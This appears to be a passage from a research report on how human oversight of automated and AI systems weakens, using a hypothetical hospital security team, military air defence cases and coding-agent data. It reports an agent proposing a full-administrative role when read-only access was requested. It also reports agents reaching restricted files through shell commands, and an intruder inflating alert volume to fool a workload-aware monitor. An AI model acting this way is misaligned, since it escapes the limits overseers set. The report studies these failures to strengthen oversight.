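None of these studies varied how much time analysts had, but an experiment in pathology did. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants repeated the task two weeks later, this time shown an AI system's estimates. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

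The researchers counted a case of automation bias when a participant first placed an image on the correct side of the 25% threshold that matters for a DNA test, then switched to the wrong side in agreement with an incorrect AI estimate. Time pressure from the countdown did not make these cases more frequent. They made up 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. But the participants' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

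With only 19 cases on each side and widely varying errors, the researchers described this difference without testing its significance. The evidence that people relied more on the AI under pressure is firmer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Participants with more professional experience relied on it less.

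The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone in this way, so the chance of following a wrong estimate must have been higher than 7%. However, some participants might have changed their answers on a second viewing even without AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided to measure this. Overall, AI support made the estimates more accurate, with or without the countdown.

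An analyst can only approve or reject isolating RAD-14, but decisions about how many machines to isolate can vary in scale. Under pressure, the hospital's analyst might approve bad proposals no more often than before, but those approved might be more sweeping, such as closing the whole radiology subnet instead of isolating one workstation. A count of wrong approvals would not reveal this, so the hospital would also have to record how much disruption each one caused.

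Pathologists and SOC analysts have relevant expertise, which many participants in automation bias research lack. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined 13 studies relevant to automation bias, nine of which found it. Much of the stronger evidence came from paid online workers judging matters they had no stake in or knowledge of. Where experts performed a task from their own work, four studies found no automation bias and three found much weaker evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

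Expertise may therefore explain why analysts in the phishing trial mostly kept to their own judgement when the tool gave a verdict of "malicious". It did not protect them when the tool wrongly gave a verdict of "harmless", even though they were professionals doing a familiar task and money depended on their accuracy. The hospital shouldn't assume that hiring experienced analysts is enough to keep a check on what its tools dismiss.

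### Approval rates and seeded errors

An approval rate combines two things, how good the proposals are and how well the reviewer checks them. Let $e$ be the share of proposals that are bad, $c$ the share of bad ones that the reviewer refuses, and $f$ the share of good ones that the reviewer refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then

$$A = 1 - ec - (1-e)f$$

Suppose the hospital's services make 200 proposals in a month and two are bad. One analyst refuses only those two. A colleague on the same queue refuses two at random. Both approve 99% of proposals, but the first catches both bad ones and the second usually catches neither. The hospital wants to know $c$, but when bad proposals are this rare, the approval rate is almost no help in estimating it.

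Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. He argues that a reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing. This holds only over a long enough period. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, there is an 82% chance that a run of 200 contains no bad ones, and a careful analyst would then rightly approve them all.

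An override rate close to the agent's error rate can still mislead. In the calculation for the phishing trial, the agent judged 100 emails malicious and was wrong about 20. Analysts overrode 19 of the 100 verdicts, but about 10 of those overrides released malicious emails, and 11 of the agent's 20 errors stood. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) rightly warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends examining individual cases, the reasons for refusals and the time reviewers spend.

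A seeded error measures $c$ directly, because the person who planted it knows the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, one planted command per session revealed far more about the testers than their overall approval rate could. But a catch rate alone doesn't show whether the tool has weakened the reviewer. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54% of the planted false negatives, 29 points lower than the control group, which saw no verdicts. They caught 46% of the planted false positives, so without the control group they would have seemed to check harmless verdicts at least as well as malicious ones. The hospital could make the same comparison by hiding the services' recommendation from analysts in some of its seeded cases.

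What the test measures also depends on where the hospital plants the errors. An unjustified request to isolate RAD-14 tests only the analyst's approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about companies that develop advanced AI, proposes planting flaws across all the activity of AI agents and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people detect. It reports that less than 0.01% of this activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the reviewers would leave out almost all of it.

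The hospital could do the equivalent by safely simulating an intrusion on the radiology network and seeing whether anyone responds. This would test the detection and investigation services as well as the analyst.

Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the services make, or analysts may catch the planted ones and miss the others. They should also be rare, since people find more bad requests when they expect them. If an analyst approves a planted isolation, the software has to block it.

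When tests are rare, it takes a long time to get precise results. If the hospital planted one bad proposal a week for 20 weeks and its analysts caught half of them, their true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A serious failure would show up sooner, since ten misses in a row would already be strong evidence that the analysts catch no more than about a quarter of bad proposals.

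## Whether training and organisation can keep the decision with people

Air defence crews have been in much the same position as the hospital's analyst since the 1980s. A computer tracks more objects than people could follow, classifies them and proposes which to shoot, and the crew has seconds or minutes to agree. Armed forces also have far more control than a hospital over who sits at the console, how they train and which mode the machine runs in, so if training and organisation can keep decisions with people, there should be evidence of it in air defence.

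The US Army's Patriot air defence system combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

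One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. When it entered service in 1984, official guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, units had little choice but to use it, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army regarded the result as a triumph and came to trust the mode more than it deserved. It also shortened training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley drafted a warning about these problems in 1992, but it had no effect.

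### A Tornado and an F/A-18

At 2:48 am on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile and other signs. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded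 it.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

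The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and it listed those rules among the causes. It also listed the classification criteria, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and isolation, the identification procedures, the Tornado's transponder and route, and the instructions given to aircrew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

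The crew had the authority to approve, but the software had noticed the object and combined the evidence about it. The missing reply must have looked like confirmation to the crew. But the software already counted a missing reply as one of its reasons for calling something a missile, so the crew was in effect checking the software's conclusion against part of the evidence it was based on.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a missile track appeared on the system near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available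 launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Accounts differ on where the track came from. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that a battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the command centre had then made the same mistake. Hawley believes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair hindsight.

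The standby arrangement gave a person control over firing, but it failed because that person did not know, or forgot in the moment, what the control would do. A hospital could make the same mistake with a pause button. If the services are paused with twelve isolations waiting, an analyst who presses "resume" to look at the queue might take all twelve machines offline.

### What the crews had learned

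The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. American units fired on eleven occasions, and two of those brought down friendly aircraft. That is only one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of all engagements. Missile batteries face the same base-rate problem as the hospital's alert filter, because hostile missiles are so rare compared with friendly aircraft.

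*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review that began at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence, explains why crews did not make up for the software's errors. Operational tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that knowledge never reached training or procedures. Army investigators criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Crews who were good at the drills thought they were ready for combat. Personnel practices also put inexperienced people in key positions. The investigators concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

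According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

Hawley had predicted the trouble and been ignored, so he is not neutral. But the British board reached the same view of the training. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system, and it called for more operator control, which would need new software and displays as well as new training.

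It is less clear which mode the batteries were in. Hawley writes as though they were in automatic mode throughout. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. The British summary is consistent with this for the Tornado, because it says the crew decided to launch. If that battery was in semi-automatic mode, requiring human approval did not save the aircraft.

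### After the reforms

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in practice the rule took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

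The Army also changed its training. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question a classification and look for evidence against it. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. The same kinds of error recurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

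This is discouraging, but it is a weak test of what training can do, because the Army never fully adopted the training that Hawley's team recommended, and nobody compared crews who had the new lessons with crews who did not. Hawley can show that a fatal accident, several inquiries and a motivated general were not enough to get a large organisation to spend much more time on training. He also now doubts the goal itself. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and he is no longer sure what training would prepare them to do it.

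Operators who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack, so he doesn't conclude that people should approve everything. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to check it more closely. He also wants designers to test prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design. In Patriot's development, most serious testing came when the design was nearly final.

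### The Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis is a shipborne system that does much the same job as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because very different organisations operate very similar technology.

| Step | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | The crew does it, or switches on separate automatic rules for querying transponders, assigning identities and removing false tracks | The crew does it, or switches on one mode that assigns identities |
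| Choosing targets | The system picks out threats, and people fire | The system ranks threats, and people fire |
| Firing automatically | The system fires at threats that meet set conditions unless someone stops it | The system does the same |

Aegis crews can automate individual parts of the identification process and limit a rule for transponder queries to a particular area. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what it does. A hospital choosing a product could check whether analysts can switch off automatic ranking for radiology while keeping it for office laptops, or whether a single switch controls both.

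The larger difference between Patriot and Aegis is in doctrine. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to an unidentified contact. The Tornado's crew might have lived if Patriot's operators had learned the same habit and had aircraft to send. But the manual also tells crews to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes, so a crew with only a minute to decide can reach the same decision under either doctrine.

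On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired because of that report.

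Here the people combined the data themselves and reached the wrong conclusion, although the data was largely correct. They expected an attack and interpreted the data as evidence of one. Something similar could happen at the hospital during a ransomware scare if an analyst who is sure that the intruder is in radiology overrides a service that has correctly classified the traffic as a backup.

The comparison does not establish which service's approach is better. A warship has a large crew and good communications, while a Patriot battery may be alone in a desert. The two services also faced different threats, and there were too few disasters over several decades to estimate a rate for either. The comparison does show that neither default is safe without a procedure for when the person and the machine disagree. On the Vincennes, nobody stopped to ask why the display showed the aircraft climbing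 when people were reporting that it was descending.

### A little knowledge of AI

Hawley's remedies assume that people who understand a machine better will rely on it more sensibly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that this is true only above a certain level of understanding. They recruited representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers varied how competent or well tested the adviser was said to be, and asked participants about their background in AI.

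People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to distrust the AI's advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how the adviser was described.

A half-day course in which the hospital's analysts watch the new services handle ten incidents perfectly might move them from wariness to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people's knowledge of AI at random, so those who knew a little may have differed in other ways from those who knew a lot. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and experiments on automation bias with serving military personnel remain rare. The hospital would do best to test its own course by planting errors before and after it and checking whether analysts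 catch more of them afterwards.

### Measures proposed for AI tools

Several groups have proposed ways to keep reviewers of AI systems alert and competent. The longest list comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on research into automation, psychology and interface design but report no trial results of their own. The evidence for the main measures is uneven:

| Measure | What the hospital would do | Evidence |
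|---|---|---|
| Forming a view first | Have analysts record a decision before they see the recommendation | Indirect support from experiments on other tasks |
| Forced-review samples | Send analysts some cases that the services would have settled alone | Proposed, without trial results |
| Seeded errors | Plant bad proposals in the queue | Good for measuring what reviewers catch, unproven as a way to improve it |
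| Rotation | Move analysts between assisted and unassisted work | Proposed, without trial results |
| Work without the tool | Have analysts investigate some cases from the logs | Sensible in principle, but military experience shows that routine drills are not enough |
| Load-aware routing | Send analysts fewer cases when they are busy | Untested |

People who form a view first, as Ghanem also requires of approvers, can still abandon a correct one. The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered before they saw any advice, and some still followed wrong advice. Forming a view first would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes either, because they already had a firm view and failed to take in what their system showed. A hospital that adopts this measure therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as bringing in a second analyst whenever the first analyst's recorded decision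 about a clinical machine differs from the tool's recommendation.

The measure takes time, since the analyst has to investigate before seeing the answer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, which gives suppliers a reason to leave them out. The hospital could reserve the measure for high-stakes actions and a random sample of the rest.

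Seeded errors are more useful if missing one leads to action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get quicker while approvals stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for further evidence when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it to judge performance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. For example, an analyst who knows that slow reviews look conscientious can leave a case open without reviewing it.

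Rotation can help or harm, depending on whether analysts change tasks or departments. Moving an analyst from assisted triage to unassisted investigation for an afternoon relieves fatigue and keeps investigative skills in use. Moving the analyst to another department after a year would repeat the Army's practice with Patriot operators, which Hawley blames for their lack of expertise. Shorter shifts and compulsory breaks would relieve some of the fatigue without reducing expertise.

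Practice without the tool is meant to preserve skill, but Hawley warns that simulators struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person has to step in. He quotes the Defense Science Board asking for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". For the hospital's analysts, that might mean a practice intrusion in which the investigation service's report reads well but is wrong, or in which the pharmacy's log feed has stopped and nobody has told them.

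Mitchell and colleagues add measures that change the organisation rather than how the reviewer thinks. The person who approves should not benefit from approving, and managers should drop targets that reward volume. A hospital that counts closed tickets per shift rewards its analysts for agreeing with the services, whatever it tells them in training. These changes need no new software and still work when the analyst is tired.

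### Routing by workload on a submarine

The most detailed of the newer proposals, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), is for submarines. It describes a hypothetical sailor who helps run the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. A real intrusion appears in the same list as an outdated printer and an expired antivirus signature. Some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others will never clear, so the sailor learns to ignore the display.

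Most systems that decide which alerts a person should see consider only the alert itself, such as how confident the AI is. Conklin and colleagues propose also estimating how much attention the sailor has to spare, using data the submarine already records rather than wearable sensors. A torpedo in the water, more than fifteen tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour would indicate a high workload, while sailing deep with few contacts would indicate a low one.

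They estimate exposure to cyber attack separately, mainly from whether the submarine is communicating with the outside. During a routine communications window, the workload is low and exposure is high, so the system should show the sailor more. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, it should hold back minor alerts. For each alert, the system then either handles it alone and logs it, asks the sailor to check the riskiest step, asks for a full review, or passes it to a team on shore if the submarine can communicate.

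Suppose a spot check takes 2 minutes and a full review takes 10. In a quiet hour, a sailor with 30 minutes to spare can handle seven cases, with two full reviews and five spot checks. In a busy hour with the same seven cases, a sailor with 6 minutes to spare can do only three spot checks. The other four cases go to the AI, or to the shore team if there is a connection. The proposal thus protects the quality of human decisions partly by reducing their number when the crew is under most strain.

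Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could make the sailor complacent as the AI handles more. So they require the system to keep every alert it settled alone for later audit, and to send the sailor some cases for review regardless. They also say that their main claim, that the submarine's surroundings predict how well a person reviews alerts, is a hypothesis. The thresholds still need to be calibrated against real recordings and reviews.

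The paper's table of signals leaves out the volume of alerts unrelated to cyber attack, with a warning that an adversary might be able to influence alert volume. Yet the paper's description of the system includes alert volume in the estimate of the sailor's capacity. If alert volume counts, an intruder could set off many trivial alerts, make the sailor appear overloaded and so raise the threshold for what the sailor is shown. A hospital that borrowed the idea should estimate workload from things an intruder can't easily change, such as how many analysts are on shift.

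### What European law asks of overseers

American air defences have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever defined it clearly, and that developers considered it met if someone was at the console. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

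The Act does not cover military systems, but its duty to make limitations understandable deals directly with one of Patriot's failures, since testers knew about the misclassifications and crews did not. Mitchell and colleagues object, however, that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. Patriot's crew could have declined to fire, and the law can protect that ability without providing the extra minute, or the link to headquarters, that would have made it useful.

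These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect that July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The hospital's four services would probably fall outside them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, but under its recitals, which guide interpretation, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count. A security product could still qualify because of another function. The list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, so a tool that scores staff as possible insider threats might be high-risk, as might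 one that scores the hospital's analysts on how carefully they review the services' proposals.

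## Whether the limits hold once operators depend on the service

Operators can widen a service's permissions even when other software enforces them and prevents the service from widening them itself. The more operators rely on the service, the more reasons they find to do so.

The hospital's limits could loosen in three ways while the services stay the same. An administrator could widen a permission, for instance by adding clinical servers to the list of machines that the execution service may isolate. The hospital could leave the permissions alone but let the services settle more cases without asking the analyst. Or it could lose the staff, skills and fallback procedures it needs to work without the services, so that nobody could realistically switch them off. In each case the investigation service still stops after its ten minutes, so it still counts as a bounded service.

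Some of these changes are much harder to undo than others. An administrator can take a server off the list in a minute, but teaching people to investigate from the logs again might take years.

### Wider permissions

Coding agents provide unusually direct evidence on permissions because users record them in settings files. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can start almost any program on the computer. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

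A rule can be harmless, such as one that lets the agent list the files in a folder. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Since the agent can write code, permission to run Python lets it do nearly anything its user could do. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. About half of the rule-writers have in effect removed the limit if the percentages cover only them, and nearly every rule-writer has if they cover all users.

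Many operators may not know how much their rules allow. Someone who is tired of approving Python scripts writes a rule allowing Python, but the rule doesn't list what a Python script can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same loophole in 77 of its 290 reports, where the product restricted the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands. An agent that could not read a file with its reading tool could read it through the shell. Of the reports that describe real harm or a working attack, 42% involved something outside the project the agent was working on.

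Users also remove limits that the software itself enforces, such as a sandbox that restricts which files a command can reach. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox fitted the work badly, for example by blocking tests or builds. Several products then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and the paper finds that repeated offers push users to disable it altogether. Such a limit lasts only as long as people tolerate it. In the hospital, each approval lapses after fifteen minutes. If a slow network made isolations fail at the sixteenth minute every few nights, somebody would probably extend the limit to an hour for reasons unrelated to the safety of the service.

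An agent can also propose the wider permission itself. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. A person who knew only that someone needed billing access might have approved the role.

These figures describe programmers, who can often restore their files from an earlier version and may reasonably take more risks than a hospital. They show that users loosened their limits, but not how much damage followed.

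### From preview to default

The automatic check, auto mode, spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. Users had to switch it on, and the company recommended using it in isolated environments. It became available to all users of the coding agent on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. It stayed optional for large enterprises and customers using the agent through cloud platforms, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too within about a month. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on individual and team plans.

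Anthropic's warning at first covered everything outside an isolated environment. By August, it had narrowed to high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which Anthropic advised users to review themselves. The change had some basis, because Anthropic had run several tests in between, including the one in which paid testers missed most of the planted commands.

Whether the new default loosens a limit depends on how the user worked before. It adds a check for someone who had bypassed every prompt, but removes a safeguard for someone who read each prompt carefully. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to permit any code until the user switches to another mode. The users most certain to move were those who had never chosen a mode and so still approved actions by hand. They moved to auto mode after a notice, while users who had chosen another default, which could include bypassing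 the prompts, might see a single message asking if they wanted to switch.

Customers then arrange their work around not having to answer prompts. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic describes, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. If each action needed approval again, nobody would be available overnight to give it. Gusto, another customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and had begun bypassing them. Auto mode's check has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic says that among business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes, though busier teams may have been keener to adopt it. Either way, a manager who has planned for the extra output will be reluctant to give it up.

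### Approving less and interrupting more

If fewer cases reach a person for approval, that person may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used its coding agent before auto mode existed, found evidence that experienced users do watch. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

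Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is the "human on the loop" supervision that several security chiefs want. The finding also counts against the simplest version of the argument for drift, in which people grow steadily more passive.

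The increase in interruptions is small in absolute terms, however, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening "much more often". Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Only 32% supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users have what they need or want to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mixture of reasons as everyone else, they add context or a correction in about three in every hundred turns.

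Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely anyone watches. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Both figures are averages, so they don't show that people interrupt in the same sessions that they leave on automatic approval.

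Interrupting suits software development because a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and go back to the previous version. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving actions to interrupting them may be slower, or look different, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. The hospital's execution service needs perhaps a second to isolate a machine, which is too fast for an analyst to interrupt. An analyst who watches instead of approving would need a delay before each isolation, or a quick way to reverse it.

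Outside the coding agent, in other companies' products built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. The true figures may be lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. The drop is understandable, since a complex task has too many steps to approve one by one, but it means people were less often involved in the work that was hardest to check.

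The coding agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight but admits that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A hospital service that asks when it is unsure would bring the analyst into many difficult cases, but this would not help when the service is confident and wrong.

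### How one defence product stopped asking

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects computers and servers, has gone through a similar change over a longer period. After an alert, the product checks the affected machine for malicious files and processes and prepares to remove or contain any it finds. At first, it waited for approval by default before doing so. The dates below come from three Microsoft documents: *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021), *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, and *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026).

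| Date | What changed | What stayed as it was |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | New customers get automatic removal by default | Older customers, who still approve removals unless they choose otherwise |
| 16 February 2021 | Customers who had opted into preview features move to automatic removal | Groups of devices for which a customer had already chosen a setting |
| Early September 2026 | The separate investigation step disappears, along with the option to start it by hand, and response runs inside the always-on antivirus | The equivalent feature in Defender for Office 365 |

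Microsoft said it changed the default because it had improved the accuracy of its malware detection and added a way to undo removals, and because customers who kept the approval step stayed at risk while actions waited. Under the approval setting, a request that nobody answers for seven days lapses and counts as a refusal. This failure differs from rubber-stamping because nobody has looked at the request and the malicious file stays in place.

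Microsoft also reported that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with less automation. The comparison does not count harmless files that the product removed by mistake, and customers who choose full automation may differ from the rest in other ways. The settings themselves also account for part of the difference, because the approval setting removes nothing until someone clicks. In 2024, more than three years after the figure first appeared, Microsoft's documentation still described it as data from "the past year".

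Removing a malicious file is usually easy to reverse. Microsoft lets customers undo removals in bulk and protect their own applications by adding them to an allow list. Most hospitals would probably choose automatic removal if asked. But a hospital that signed up in September 2020 and kept the default has delegated this decision without anyone there choosing to do so.

The hospital's analysts have also since lost the ability to start automated investigations, and scripts that used to start them need rewriting. They can still run a full antivirus scan on a suspicious machine. Microsoft says the aim is to "lift the onus of protection from customers". It also warns that the investigations will no longer appear as a separate record type, which may affect monitoring and reporting. If so, the hospital would find it harder to check how well the automatic response was working.

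### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators lose the means to take over from an automated system. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operators get less practice than they did before automation.

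Bainbridge distinguished several things that an operator loses. Manual skill fades without use. Operators learn how the process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. They also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. She noted that operators in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The hospital's analyst, woken at three in the morning when the investigation service fails, would not have that much time if the intruder moved at the average speed.

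Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. The plant depended on skills that their successors would never acquire. The university SOC that tried an AI companion was in this position, because its managers let only experienced analysts use the tool. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, might need the greatest investment in training. A hospital is likely to do the opposite and cut the training budget because nothing has gone wrong.

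Her paper is an argument from industrial experience and earlier research, and does not measure how fast expertise disappears. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the large intestine with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

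| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it was still lower after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work unaided.

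Deskilling is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI. The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Their own searching may have become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Doctors who had grown used to the markers might also have searched less carefully when there were none, a habit they could correct sooner than they could regain lost skill.

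A SOC could run a stronger version of this study on itself. Every month, starting before it relies heavily on the services, it could withhold their output from a random selection of cases and see whether the analysts' unaided results get worse. It should keep the caseload the same in both groups, since a change in caseload is part of why the Polish figures are hard to interpret.

### A narrow component that everything needs

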